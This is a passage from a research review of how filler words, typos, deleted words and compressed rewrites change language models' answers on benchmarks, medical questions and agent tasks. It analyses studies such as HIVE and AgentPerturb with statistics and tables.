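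> p = 2 × P(9 or fewer heads in 24 tosses) = 2 × 0.154 ≈ 0.31

Hu and colleagues use the mid-p test, a slightly less conservative version, which gives 0.23 here. With either test, the 3-point loss is weak evidence that fillers do harm. It isn't evidence that they are harmless, because 200 items are too few to tell. With 1,000 items and the same proportions, 75 answers would get worse and 45 would get better, and p would fall to about 0.008.

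The flip rate measures how often individual answers change. If this model had HIVE's noise floor of 7.5%, about 15 of the 200 answers would flip without any perturbation, and 24 or more would flip in only about 2% of such runs. So the fillers probably affect individual answers, even though there is little evidence that they make the model worse overall. The tester would have to measure the floor for the same model and questions to be sure, because 7.5% is an average over all of HIVE's models and benchmarks.

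A large experiment will also produce some small p-values by chance. HIVE has more than 500 combinations of model, benchmark and condition. At the usual threshold of 0.05, more than 25 of them would look significant even if no perturbation had any effect. Hu and colleagues therefore apply a Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires smaller p-values when there are more comparisons.

### Could the scoring method be at fault?

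These statistics don't help if the scorer marks correct answers wrong. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that such errors explain much of the prompt sensitivity found in earlier research. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, wording the instructions in twelve ways. They compared the usual automatic scoring with scoring by a language-model judge, which saw the question, the correct answer and the tested model's response.

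The scoring method made the most striking difference for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. The automatic method compared the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options. By that method, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge scored the same model's written answers instead, accuracy averaged 90% and the standard deviation was half a point.

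The problem is crude scoring more than automatic scoring in general. For the MATH benchmark, Hua and colleagues used a program that simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, and its results were about as stable as the judge's.

However, an average can stay stable while individual answers change. Human annotators checked the responses to 50 questions from each benchmark and found that the twelve responses were all right or all wrong for only 73% of the questions. Hua and colleagues interpret this as strong agreement, but it also means that success varied across wordings on about a quarter of the questions. Some of that variation will be noise, because twelve runs give the result on a borderline question many chances to change.

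The objection may not apply to fillers and missing words. The twelve wordings changed how the prompt asked for an answer, including whether the options had letters or numbers, so it isn't surprising that the form of the answers changed too. A filler in the middle of an arithmetic problem doesn't change those instructions. Hu and colleagues read the 20 conversational failures mentioned above and found none caused by the answer's format. This is evidence against the objection, though the sample is small and comes from one model and one benchmark.

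The best recent evidence that these losses are not just scoring errors comes from Romanou and colleagues. They let each model reason freely and then put its chosen letter inside a marked tag, so the scorer could ignore everything else. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, typos still lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 4.3 points and that of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by 9.3 points. A model that omits the tag could still lose credit for a correct choice, so this method reduces scoring errors but doesn't eliminate them.

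A strict scorer is sometimes the right choice. When Romanou and colleagues inserted spaces inside words in HumanEval's programming tasks, some models copied those spaces into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number". A lenient judge might accept the program's logic even though the program won't run.

Scoring artefacts seem to be a strong explanation for large swings between instruction formats, but a weaker one for losses from fillers or deletions. Scoring the same outputs both ways would test this directly.

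Judges can also be inconsistent. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) had twelve models judge the same material five times, and every combination of model and judging prompt gave consistent verdicts at least 95.5% of the time. But *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that verdicts also depend on the wording of the judging prompt. Rewordings that were closer in meaning did not produce more consistent scores, and no wording was consistently the best. A tester should therefore use the same judging prompt for both halves of a matched pair. The judge should probably also see the clean question both times, since the fillers may affect its verdicts too.

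## How much do filler words change model answers?

In the HIVE experiment, adding filler words to clean written questions lowered accuracy by an average of 2.6 percentage points across five small open models and six benchmarks. That is equivalent to a drop from 590 correct answers per 1,000 questions to about 564. When Hu and colleagues used a program to remove the fillers from conversational rewrites of the same questions, accuracy did not recover at all.

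The table shows both tests. The changes are in percentage points, except in the last row.

| Benchmark | Clean accuracy | Fillers added to clean question | Conversational rewrite | Same rewrite, fillers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.8% | −3.4 | −5.7 | −6.2 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 67.9% | −2.0 | −5.1 | −5.8 |
| GSM1k | 65.1% | −1.6 | −5.1 | −4.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.6% | −1.9 | −1.6 | −1.3 |
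| TruthfulQA | 58.6% | −3.6 | −4.1 | −5.0 |
| HumanEval | 69.9% | −3.0 | −6.2 | −6.7 |
| Overall, in points | | −2.6 | −4.59 | −4.80 |
| Overall, relative to clean accuracy | | −4.4% | −7.4% | −7.6% |

The last two rows show the same losses in different units. The overall figures in points appear to weight every question equally, so HumanEval, which has fewer questions, counts slightly less than the other benchmarks.

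### Fillers added to clean questions

Filler words lower scores about as much on multiple-choice questions as on questions where the model has to write out a solution. The average loss is about 2.8 points on the multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA, and 2.5 points on the other four, which test arithmetic and code. Rewriting the whole question conversationally lowers scores about as much as fillers do on multiple choice (2.9 points), but roughly twice as much on arithmetic and code (5.5 points).

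The 1.9-point drop on MMLU-Pro is a relative loss of 5.8%, because the models got only a third of its clean questions right. The relative loss on GSM8K was smaller, at 4.7%.

Changes in meaning don't explain these losses. When Hu and colleagues excluded the items whose meaning their judge marked as altered, the relative loss fell only from 4.4% to 4.3%. For comparison, typos from hitting a neighbouring key lowered scores by 3.1 points. The tester decides how many typos and fillers to insert, so this comparison doesn't show that typos are inherently worse.

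Memorisation might explain part of the loss on GSM8K, because its questions have been public for years and a filler could stop a model from recognising one it saw in training. GSM1k has newly written problems in the same style. For the spoken rewrites as a group, 79% of the GSM8K loss remains on GSM1k, and Hu and colleagues conclude that memorisation is not the main cause. The evidence for fillers alone is less clear. The loss from fillers is 1.6 points on GSM1k and 3.4 on GSM8K, but this difference is only about twice its standard error, so it could be chance.

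The models differ a good deal:

- Llama-3.1-8B fell to 54.9% with added fillers, practically the same as its 54.7% on the conversational rewrites.
- Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B fell part of the way towards their conversational scores.
- Phi-4 barely changed.

With 14 billion parameters, Phi-4 is the largest of the five, but a single model can't show that size is the reason.

Across the 25 combinations of model and seed, the overall loss averages 2.6 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard deviation is larger on single benchmarks, at 2.5 to 3.4 points for most and 7.8 for HumanEval. Some of this spread is noise. At the experiment's noise floor of 7.5%, the difference between two runs on 200 questions has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points even without fillers. Because results vary so much on HumanEval, its average change of −3.0 points is a poor guide to how fillers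 would affect any particular model's code.

### Why removing the fillers didn't help

If fillers lower accuracy, deleting them should raise it again. Hu and colleagues found that the conversational rewrites lowered accuracy by 4.59 points with their fillers and by 4.80 points without them. The difference of 0.22 points, with a standard deviation of 1.08 over the 25 combinations, is compatible with no effect. A rough 95% interval for the effect of deleting fillers runs from a further loss of 0.7 points to a recovery of 0.2, so the test was precise enough to detect even a partial recovery.

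One explanation is that the fillers in the rewrites and the rambling wording around them may each be enough to make a model fail on a question, so removing only one would still leave the model failing. Hu and colleagues call this overdetermination.

The wording is still far from the original after the filler words are removed. The conversational rewrite of Miguel's problem becomes "so, if Miguel, uses two pads of paper, every week", and continues as one long sentence. On average, a stripped question has 55 words, compared with 41 in the clean version, about four times as many commas, and less than one full stop, compared with 2.4.

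The sizes of the losses fit this explanation. Adding fillers lowers the score by 2.6 points, and the stripped rewrite lowers it by 4.8. If fillers and rambling wording caused errors on different questions, a rewrite with both should lose about 7.4 points, but it loses only 4.6. The two problems would have to affect largely the same questions, which is plausible if some questions are so fragile that almost any disturbance leads to a wrong answer.

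Alternatively, the rewriter's fillers may have been harmless to begin with. HIVE's insertion rule ignores grammar, while the rewriter puts fillers where a speaker might hesitate and spreads a similar number over a longer text. Perhaps fillers cause a loss on their own only when they are dense and awkwardly placed.

A tester could separate the two explanations by inserting fillers at fixed intervals into the stripped rewrites. If the rambling wording already makes models miss the fragile questions, accuracy should stay about 4.8 points below the score on clean questions. If regularly spaced fillers cause additional errors, the loss should grow towards 7.4 points.

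Other results in the experiment show more directly that a model can lose accuracy without many fillers. The rewrites in the style of a prepared talk contain only occasional hesitations, yet they lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on average, about as much as the nine fillers that the insertion rule adds. Phi-4 lost 6.2 points on GSM8K when the questions were conversational, but adding fillers barely changed its accuracy, so fillers alone don't seem to be enough to cause such a loss in that model.

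Hu and colleagues attribute the drop in scores to a transcript's structure rather than its fillers. This fairly describes the conversational rewrites, but it would be misleading as a general claim about fillers, because adding them to a clean question, which has no rambling structure, still lowers the score by 2.6 points.

### Disfluent text in other tasks

*Mind the Pause* (Kumar, Gain and Ekbal, 2026) tested two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, in Hindi, Marathi and Bengali, using expert ratings rather than accuracy on exam questions. For each language, native-speaking experts wrote 100 questions about a passage that had a fluent and a disfluent version, then rated the models' answers from 1 to 5.

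Ratings were 0.42 to 0.66 points lower for the disfluent version in all six combinations of model and language. The paper's introduction gives a range of 0.5 to 1.6, which doesn't match its table. The models did poorly even on fluent text, with average ratings between 1.58 and 2.80, so their results are weak evidence of how disfluency would affect a system that can do the task well.

The same models translated 100 real speech transcripts, in both fluent and disfluent versions, between pairs of these languages. Translations of the disfluent versions scored 2.0 to 4.7 points lower on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a 100-point scale. This drop probably overstates how much the models misunderstood. If the human translation is fluent, a model that translates every hesitation loses points for the extra words even when it gets the meaning right.

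Kumar and colleagues used passages with repetitions, false starts and corrections as well as fillers. Their results support the view that disfluent text is harder for small models, but they can't show how much of the difficulty comes from "um" or its equivalents.

### Hedging in medical questions

Rewording a patient's request for advice can change what a model recommends. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) changed the style of patients' messages while trying to keep the medical facts the same. The study used 61 messages from cancer patients, with summaries generated by GPT-4, and 147 health questions from Reddit. It tested four models that are now old: GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med.

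For two of the changes, Llama-3-8B rewrote the message:

- **Uncertain:** It added hedges such as "well", "kind of" and "maybe", and verbs such as "think" and "suppose". "I've developed a rash" became "I think I've developed a rash", and the message ended with "I'm not sure."
- **Colourful:** It added exclamations such as "oh" and "wow", and intensifiers such as "really" and "very". The same message now began "Oh god, I've developed a rash".

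The researchers also used Llama-3-8B to label whether each reply told the patient to manage the problem at home. They ran the original messages repeatedly to measure how often the advice changed even when the message stayed the same. The figures below are percentage-point increases over that baseline.

| Change to the message | Any change in the advice about managing at home | Change towards managing at home | Wrong change towards managing at home |
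|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Extra spaces and line breaks | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |

The last column covers only messages for which the researchers had a reliable answer from a clinician. A wrong change is one where the clinician thought the patient needed more care than the model now recommended.

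Hedging clearly made the advice less stable. But it pushed patients towards staying at home no more than typing in lower case did, so there is little sign that models treat an unsure patient as a less serious case. Gourabathina and colleagues say that they wanted to show that replies change, and that readers shouldn't expect a particular change to occur reliably. They also found that overall clinical accuracy on these messages stayed about the same even though more of the errors were towards too little care, a shift that a tester would miss by looking only at average accuracy.

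It's debatable how much of this applies to fillers. "Well" and "kind of" are fillers in many conversations, and "oh" is close to one. "Maybe" and "I'm not sure" express doubt about the facts, which a doctor might reasonably take into account. The researchers tested all these words together, so we can't tell whether "well" alone would change the advice. They also report accuracy losses of around 7 points in simulated conversations between a patient and a doctor, but they left uncertain and colourful wording out of that experiment.

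Checking whether doctors also change their recommendations is a good way to decide whether a model's change is a mistake. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares treatment decisions by clinicians and models on cases that vary in gender, style and format.

Hedging can also be useful. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became less accurate when a prompt stated someone else's opinion assertively, and recommends hedged language for that model. The two findings are compatible because hedging makes it easier for the model to disagree with a wrong diagnosis but also makes a true symptom look like weaker evidence.

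### Does a reply copy the style of the prompt?

When people ask a model to draft an email or improve a text, the style of the reply matters as much as its content. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied whether requests in less fluent English get less fluent replies. They had a language model translate real requests that people had typed to chatbots in Chinese into English at several levels of skill. At the lowest level, one request begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate".

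The researchers had a language model rate prompts and replies from 1 to 4 on five qualities that teachers use to mark essays by learners of English: content, organisation, vocabulary, language use (mainly grammar) and mechanics (mainly spelling and punctuation).

The models mostly did not copy surface errors such as misspellings. In tests of Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, prompts with weaker content, organisation or vocabulary received replies that were weaker in the same respects, but prompts with better grammar and mechanics received replies with slightly lower ratings.

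Zhou and colleagues also measured the overall quality of replies from 34 open models. When a prompt scored one point higher on a single trait, the reply scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. Replies from a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

These differences may partly reflect missing information. At the lowest level of "content", the translator was told to make the ideas vague or off-topic. The judge then compared the reply with a fluent translation of the original request, so a model could lose marks for not addressing details it never received. Human raters gave 100 of the translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, which suggests that most but not all of the information survived. The quality judge is also imperfect, since its scores had a correlation of only 0.55 with the average human score.

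The study did not isolate filler words, and none of the five qualities it measured covers hesitation. My best guess from its results is that a model asked to draft an email will leave out a stray "um" but may reproduce some of the disorder of a rambling request. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a tester could easily do so by adding fillers to writing requests and counting the fillers in the drafts.

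### Frontier models

No published experiment from 2026 appears to add only filler words to text prompts for a frontier model and score its answers. Among the closest work, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview simulate callers who use fillers, but didn't test how well the models answer when someone else uses fillers. The losses that Romanou and colleagues found for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 came from typos, not fillers.

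HIVE's loss of 2.6 points therefore shouldn't be used as an estimate for a frontier model. The loss could be close to zero, as it was for Phi-4, or it could be larger on tasks no one has tried, such as long instructions with many conditions.

Measuring the effect would take more questions than HIVE used. If fillers turned 2% of a strong model's answers from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, a test would need about 2,350 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the one-point loss. The questions should also be fairly hard for the model, because easy ones produce few borderline answers that a filler could change.

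## How much does removing words change model answers?

Leaving out a few articles and prepositions barely changed accuracy in the HIVE experiment, while deleting up to half the words of a health text sometimes lowered a model's score by more than half. Much of the difference probably comes from which words are missing and whether a reader can work them out from the rest. But the studies differ in too many other ways to give a single figure for the harm per missing word.

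### Articles and prepositions

When Hu and colleagues deleted every second article and preposition from their clean questions, average accuracy fell by 0.15 percentage points. Accuracy fell slightly on three benchmarks and rose slightly on the other three. The largest change, a loss of 0.7 points on GSM8K, was about twice its standard error, which is unremarkable for the largest of six results.

This rule changes questions only slightly. Miguel's problem loses two words, both "a". The average question keeps about 94% of its tokens, so the rule probably removes two or three words from a 41-word question, whereas the filler rule adds about nine. Fillers caused a larger loss, 2.6 points, but this doesn't show that a missing word does less harm than an extra one. Deleting every article and preposition would be a stronger test, and HIVE already has a setting for it.

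Some prepositions matter, as in "rose to $5". The overall loss is close to zero, so either such cases are rare in these benchmarks or the models usually guess the missing word correctly.

### Words from a list

Ayadi and colleagues deleted words that appear in a longer list, whose 508 entries include "and", "to" and "actually". This was one of 15 perturbations they applied to 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. The others included typos, emoji, slang and words translated into other languages. The researchers tried each perturbation at two intensities, 4 and 16. For word-level perturbations, the intensity is the maximum number of words changed. Few trivia questions contain 16 words from the list, so deleting only listed words at the higher setting would often remove every listed word in the question.

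The table gives the accuracy of four Llama models at full precision, averaged over all 15 perturbations.

| Model size (parameters) | Unchanged questions | Intensity 4 | Intensity 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 33.8% | 19.2% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion | 54.9% | 38.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 69.1% | 51.9% | 28.3% |
| 70 billion | 72.8% | 70.6% | 50.3% |

The two largest models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, were less than 4 points apart on the unchanged questions. At intensity 4, the smaller of the two lost a quarter of its accuracy and the larger lost only 3%. This is better evidence that size helps than Phi-4's result in HIVE, because all four models belong to closely related Llama families.

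The averages are much less informative about deletion. At intensity 16, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 15.6 points across the perturbations, so some must reduce accuracy far more than others. Deleting "and" is probably one of the less harmful ones, but the paper shows deletion separately only as a point on a chart.

The study's main subject was quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Storing the 8-billion-parameter model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 did little harm to its accuracy on perturbed questions. Ayadi and colleagues also claim that quantization improves robustness. They base this mainly on how well a model's uncertainty predicts its mistakes, so it doesn't mean that a quantized model answers more of the perturbed questions correctly.

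### Words picked at random

Moradi and Samwald (2021) compared the effects of deleting a random word and repeating one. They used four early language models, BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ELMo, and trained each separately for every task. On TREC, where the model sorts questions by the type of answer they need, BERT scored 90.4 on the original test set. Its score fell to 75.1 after one deletion but only to 89.3 after one repetition.

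Deletion did more harm than repetition for every model on every task. These are the average losses over the four models, in points on each task's 100-point scale:

| Task | One word deleted | One word repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions | 15.0 | 3.0 |
| Rating the sentiment of film reviews | 18.0 | 5.0 |
| Finding names in news stories | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 10.2 | 8.8 |
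| Finding the sentence that answers a question | 13.6 | 3.9 |

Repeating a word removes no information, which probably explains why it did less harm than deletion. In the similarity task it did nearly as much harm, perhaps because the models treated the extra word as a real difference between the sentences. For example, RoBERTa gave two sentences about a man playing a trumpet a similarity score of 4.3 instead of 5 after a word was repeated in each.

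The two columns come from different samples. The repetition and clean scores cover each full test set, while the deletion scores cover 200 items per dataset that annotators had checked by hand. The deletion and clean scores are therefore not based on the same set of items. Still, a score of about 75% on 200 items has a standard error of roughly 3 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain a 15-point drop. Questions damaged by deletion can't explain most of the drop either, because the annotators had discarded them or corrected their labels.

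This is probably partly because the questions are short. "How much was a ticket for the Titanic?" has eight words, so deleting one removes an eighth of the question, and that word can be important. In another example, a question about Switzerland's national anthem lost the word "anthem" but still asked for the "national song". RoBERTa should have chosen the sentence that calls the Swiss Psalm the national anthem, but it chose one about something "frequently sung at patriotic events". A person could still find the right sentence, although the question no longer contains "anthem", the most useful word the two shared.

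These results come from older models that were much smaller than those in HIVE, and each had learned one narrow task from examples without missing words. The results are therefore weak evidence about how a current assistant would handle the same deletions.

### Content words in health texts

In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) deleted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. They call this redaction because patients may leave out private details on purpose, though tired or ill people also omit words by accident. One question was about how a drug affected a patient's "scleral icterus", a yellowing of the eyes, and "overall quality of life". Redaction reduced this to "scleral and overall quality of". Most readers can restore "life", but restoring "icterus" takes medical knowledge.

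The experiment had three tasks: judging the sentiment of tweets, assigning medical abstracts to a disease category, and answering questions about medical notes. A GPT model and a Llama model did all three, and BlueBERT, a smaller model for medical text, did the first two. Each test used 1,000 items, and the researchers deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the words. They also tested typos and homophones, such as "decease" for "disease".

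The researchers expected more harm than they found. Performance improved or fell by less than 5% of its original value in 151 of 270 cases (56%), including 38 (14%) in which it improved. But the 270 cases come from only 72 conditions (eight pairings of model and task, three perturbations and three levels). Each classification result is counted four times, once for each of four measures, and each question-answering result is counted three times. When each condition counts once, the share that was stable or improved is still 56%, but only 7% improved.

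Deleted words also did more harm than the overall figure suggests:

| Perturbation | Improved | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Homophones | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Deleting words never improved performance, and it lowered performance by at least 5% in two thirds of the conditions. Deletion caused all four severe losses. The difference from homophones may be partly due to the amounts tested, which went up to 50% of words for deletion but only 30% for homophones.

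The highest level, 50%, is extreme because Joshi and colleagues calculate the percentage from all the words in a sentence but delete only content words. In a ten-word sentence with five content words, a 50% deletion removes all five and leaves only words such as "the" and "of". Nobody could reliably answer the question that remains, so a large loss at this level is weak evidence of a flaw in the model. The 10% level is closer to what a hurried patient might type.

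The improvements also need to be interpreted with caution. One abstract about gallbladder cancer is labelled "Digestive System Disease", but the model classified the clean version as a neoplasm, or tumour. When the researchers perturbed words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model gave the expected label. Gallbladder cancer is both a tumour and a disease of the digestive system, so the first answer was arguably reasonable. Perturbing the words raised the score by removing evidence for an answer that the dataset counts as wrong.

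Joshi and colleagues submitted the paper in September 2025, so these results also don't cover models released in the past year.

### Information the task needs

If Miguel's problem doesn't say how many pads he uses, a good assistant should ask. Most tests give no credit for asking, because they count only the original answer as correct. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) scores such cases differently. When it removes necessary information, the agent can ask a simulated user, who then supplies it. The correct final answer stays the same, but the agent has to notice that information is missing to reach it.

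The study tests missing information as one of three types of perturbation, along with irrelevant additions and errors. Each type can affect the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation or the descriptions of the agent's tools, for a total of 12 combinations. The researchers applied all 12 to 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon covers work across several software applications.

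All ten models did worse on the perturbed tasks. The average relative loss was 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 5.7% and 12.6% on the two benchmarks, and Claude Opus 5 lost 15.8% and 11.6%. These figures pool all 12 combinations, only four of which involve missing information, so they don't measure the effect of missing information alone.

Xu and colleagues compared the separate combinations for five of the models, not including GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more harm than any other change. On APEX-Agents, several changes did similar harm, with errors in the procedures doing slightly more than the others. The effect of an omission therefore depends on the task, perhaps because in some tasks the agent can find the missing fact elsewhere.

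One APEX-Agents failure shows how an agent can miss a gap that it could have filled. The task was to calculate how much value an acquisition would add. The buyer's own shares were worth 17.1 times its earnings, and it was paying 4.5 times earnings for a company that earned $466 million. The correct calculation was:

> (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars

The researchers deleted the 17.1 from a plan in the earlier conversation. The figure still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could read. The agent didn't look for it there or ask the user. It reported 4.5 × 466 = 2,097 million dollars, which is the purchase price. Looking the figure up would have been as good as asking, so a tester should give credit for either.

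The researchers also read all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved the clean task but failed a perturbed version. In 27, the agent never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong. In two, it briefly expressed doubt, and in one, it recognised a problem but gave up without asking the user. The perturbations included irrelevant additions and errors as well as omissions, and the 30 cases exclude any in which the agent recovered. These cases show how this model usually fails, but not how often it notices missing information.

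The losses for individual models are also uncertain. Each model attempted each version of a task only once, and its answers vary randomly between attempts. On average, the models solved only about a quarter of the clean Toolathlon tasks, so one model's loss there can depend on six or seven tasks. Kimi-K3, for example, lost 2.5% on APEX-Agents and 28.1% on Toolathlon, and the ten models' rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated.

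In *AgentPerturb*, a language model rewrites the request without an essential fact or a required output format. The model may also change other wording, so *AgentPerturb* doesn't test word deletion alone either.

### Compressed questions

The largest drop in accuracy in HIVE came from a rewrite meant to make questions clearer. Hu and colleagues had a language model turn conversational versions of the questions into short textbook form, as a dictation tool might. The rewritten questions averaged 26 words, compared with 41 for the original questions, and accuracy was 15.3 points lower than on the originals.

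Almost all of the loss came from tasks where the model has to work out and write an answer. Accuracy fell by 23 to 26 points on the three arithmetic benchmarks and by 14 points on HumanEval's programming tasks. It fell by only 1.3 and 2.6 points on the two multiple-choice benchmarks. The rewrite did not change the answer options, which may have compensated for some of the words missing from the questions.

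Missing words are only part of the explanation, because the rewrite also changes the order of the information. The compressed version of Miguel's problem opens with the question and then merges the facts into one clause, "if he uses 2 pads of 30 sheets per week". In a separate control, moving the question to the front of otherwise unchanged arithmetic problems lowered accuracy by about 2 points. A rewrite that tightened the wording but kept the original order lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points on the same benchmarks. Both losses are much smaller than the loss from compression.

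The rewrite sometimes changes the problem. The pen problem might become "How many pens does a shop sell in 5 days if it sells 3 boxes of 12?" Without "each day", a model could reasonably answer 36 instead of 180. But the relative loss was still 14.9% after excluding the questions that HIVE's judge rejected, so compression seems to cause errors even when it preserves the meaning.

### Why the losses don't fit on one scale

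Deleting one word from a short question lowered BERT's score on TREC by 15.3 points. Rewriting longer questions to make them more than a third shorter lowered HIVE's score by the same amount. The models and tasks were different, so the match is a coincidence.

The designs differ in most of the ways that could affect the size of a loss:

| Test | What goes missing | Amount | Is the original answer still valid? | How the researchers report the effect |
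|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, function words | Articles and prepositions | Every second one | Almost always | Points, from matched pairs |
| Ayadi and colleagues | Words on a list of 508 | Up to 4 or 16 words | Usually, if the list is suitable | Accuracy, pooled with 14 other perturbations |
| Moradi and Samwald | Any word | One word | Annotators checked, and corrected some labels | Scores, compared with the full test set |
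| Joshi and colleagues | Content words | 10%, 30% or 50% of all words | Often doubtful at 50% | Four bands of relative change |
| Xu and colleagues | Facts or requirements | Varies | Yes, once the agent recovers the information | Relative loss, pooled with other perturbations |
| Hu and colleagues, compression | Whatever the rewriter drops | About 15 words net | In 73% of cases, according to a judge | Points, from matched pairs |

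Converting everything to relative losses would fix only the last column. A fair comparison would vary only the kind of word deleted. It would use the same models, questions and scoring, delete the same number of words each time, and leave the remaining words in their original order.

"Kind" covers two separate properties, because some function words are essential and some content words are not. A good test would therefore need all four combinations:

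| | The reader can recover it | The reader can't recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Function word | "of" in "3 boxes of 12 pens" | "to" in "The price rose to $5" |
| Content word | "sell" in "How many pens does it sell in 5 days?" | "12" in "3 boxes of 12 pens" |

HIVE's function-word test mostly covers the top left cell, and the missing-information part of *AgentPerturb* is closest to the bottom right. Losses would differ between the two rows if they depended mainly on grammar, and between the two columns if they depended on whether the model can recover the missing word.

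The model should answer questions in the left column as before, but for those in the right column it should ask for the missing detail or point out that the question is incomplete. Testers need to report both scores, because a model that always asked for clarification would get full marks in the right column but fail every question in the left.

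## Why do these changes cause errors, and can they be repaired?

Nobody has yet established why an inserted "um" makes a model answer wrongly. Hu and colleagues mainly argue that perturbations do harm by destroying a question's tokens, which explains errors on compressed questions much better than errors caused by fillers. The evidence is more direct for conversational rewrites, because the wrong answers show that the model misread how the facts relate. Repairs can also test these explanations, since if a repair removes the supposed cause and accuracy stays low, something else is probably responsible.

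### Lost tokens

Token survival is the share of the clean prompt's tokens still present after perturbation. If each of the eight words in "Miguel uses 2 pads of paper a week" is one token, adding "um" leaves all eight in place, so survival is 100%. Deleting "a" or mistyping "paper" as "paoer" leaves seven, so survival is 87.5%.

Hu and colleagues calculated the average survival of original tokens for 18 perturbations, using each model's own tokenizer, and compared it with the average change in accuracy. The correlation was 0.79, so perturbations that kept more of the original tokens generally reduced accuracy less. Leaving out compression, the most extreme case, raised the correlation to 0.82. Added text mattered less, with a correlation of −0.28 between the share of new tokens and the change in accuracy.

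Both figures are uncertain because there are only 18 data points. The rough 95% intervals are 0.51 to 0.92 for survival and −0.66 to 0.21 for added tokens. The real uncertainty is larger because several of the 18 points are versions of the same conversational rewrite. The results suggest that lost tokens are the bigger problem, but added tokens could still do moderate harm.

The individual perturbations fit the pattern less well than the correlation suggests:

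| Perturbation | Clean tokens kept | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Homophones | 99.0% | −0.33 |
| Question moved to the front | 95.7% | −1.8 |
| Fillers added | 94.7% | −2.6 |
| Every second article and preposition deleted | 94.2% | −0.15 |
| Question compressed | 52.1% | −15.3 |

Adding fillers and deleting function words leave almost the same share of tokens intact, but only adding fillers does noticeable harm. Hu and colleagues treat fillers as an exception and attribute the harm to dilution, since adding them increases the number of tokens by 46%. They also treat moving the question to the front as an exception, which they attribute to position.

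Token survival also treats every token as equally important. Deleting the "2" from Miguel's sentence gives the same 87.5% as deleting "a". Zhu and colleagues show how much the choice of token matters in an experiment with swapped letters, which, unlike HIVE's typos, could also change numbers. Among GSM8K problems that four open models had solved in their clean form, the models got 77% wrong when a swap hit a number, compared with 33% when it didn't. In a second experiment, on problems that contained an irrelevant sentence, swaps in the relevant part lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, while swaps in an equally long irrelevant part lowered it by 2.5.

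The most direct test of the token explanation is to change the tokens without changing the text. A tokenizer normally splits a given word the same way every time, so "cat" might always be one token. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) forced other splits, such as "c" followed by "at", and tested three models on 20 benchmarks. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, are also in HIVE. On GSM8K, random splits lowered Qwen's accuracy by 6.1 points from 87.3%, and Llama's by 11.7 points from 82.0%. Splitting everything into single characters lowered Qwen's accuracy by 8.5 points and Llama's by 16.0.

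Unfamiliar tokens therefore do harm even when the text is unchanged. But character splitting leaves hardly any of the original tokens, and both models still lost less than the 23 to 26 points lost to compression in HIVE's arithmetic tests, where about half the tokens remained. The setups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the harm from compression comes from changes to the wording and information. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) also found that character splitting did more damage than random splitting for every multilingual model and task it covered.

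None of this explains the loss from fillers, which leave nearly all of the question's tokens as they were.

### Density and placement

Zhu and colleagues also tested fillers and found almost no loss. Across 16 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 points at their 10% setting and 0.1 points at 30%. One of the four models was Llama-3.1-8B, whose performance in HIVE dropped as much with fillers as with a full conversational rewrite. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, its GSM8K score rose from 69.8% to 70.9% at the 10% setting.

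The two studies used very different amounts of filler. In a separate comparison on 500 GSM8K problems, the 10% setting lengthened the average prompt from 59 tokens to 63 (7%), compared with 46% in HIVE. The 30% setting may not have added many more tokens, because the researchers report that prompts with fillers stayed close to their clean length at every setting. The researchers also put fillers at natural pause points, which HIVE's rule doesn't take into account.

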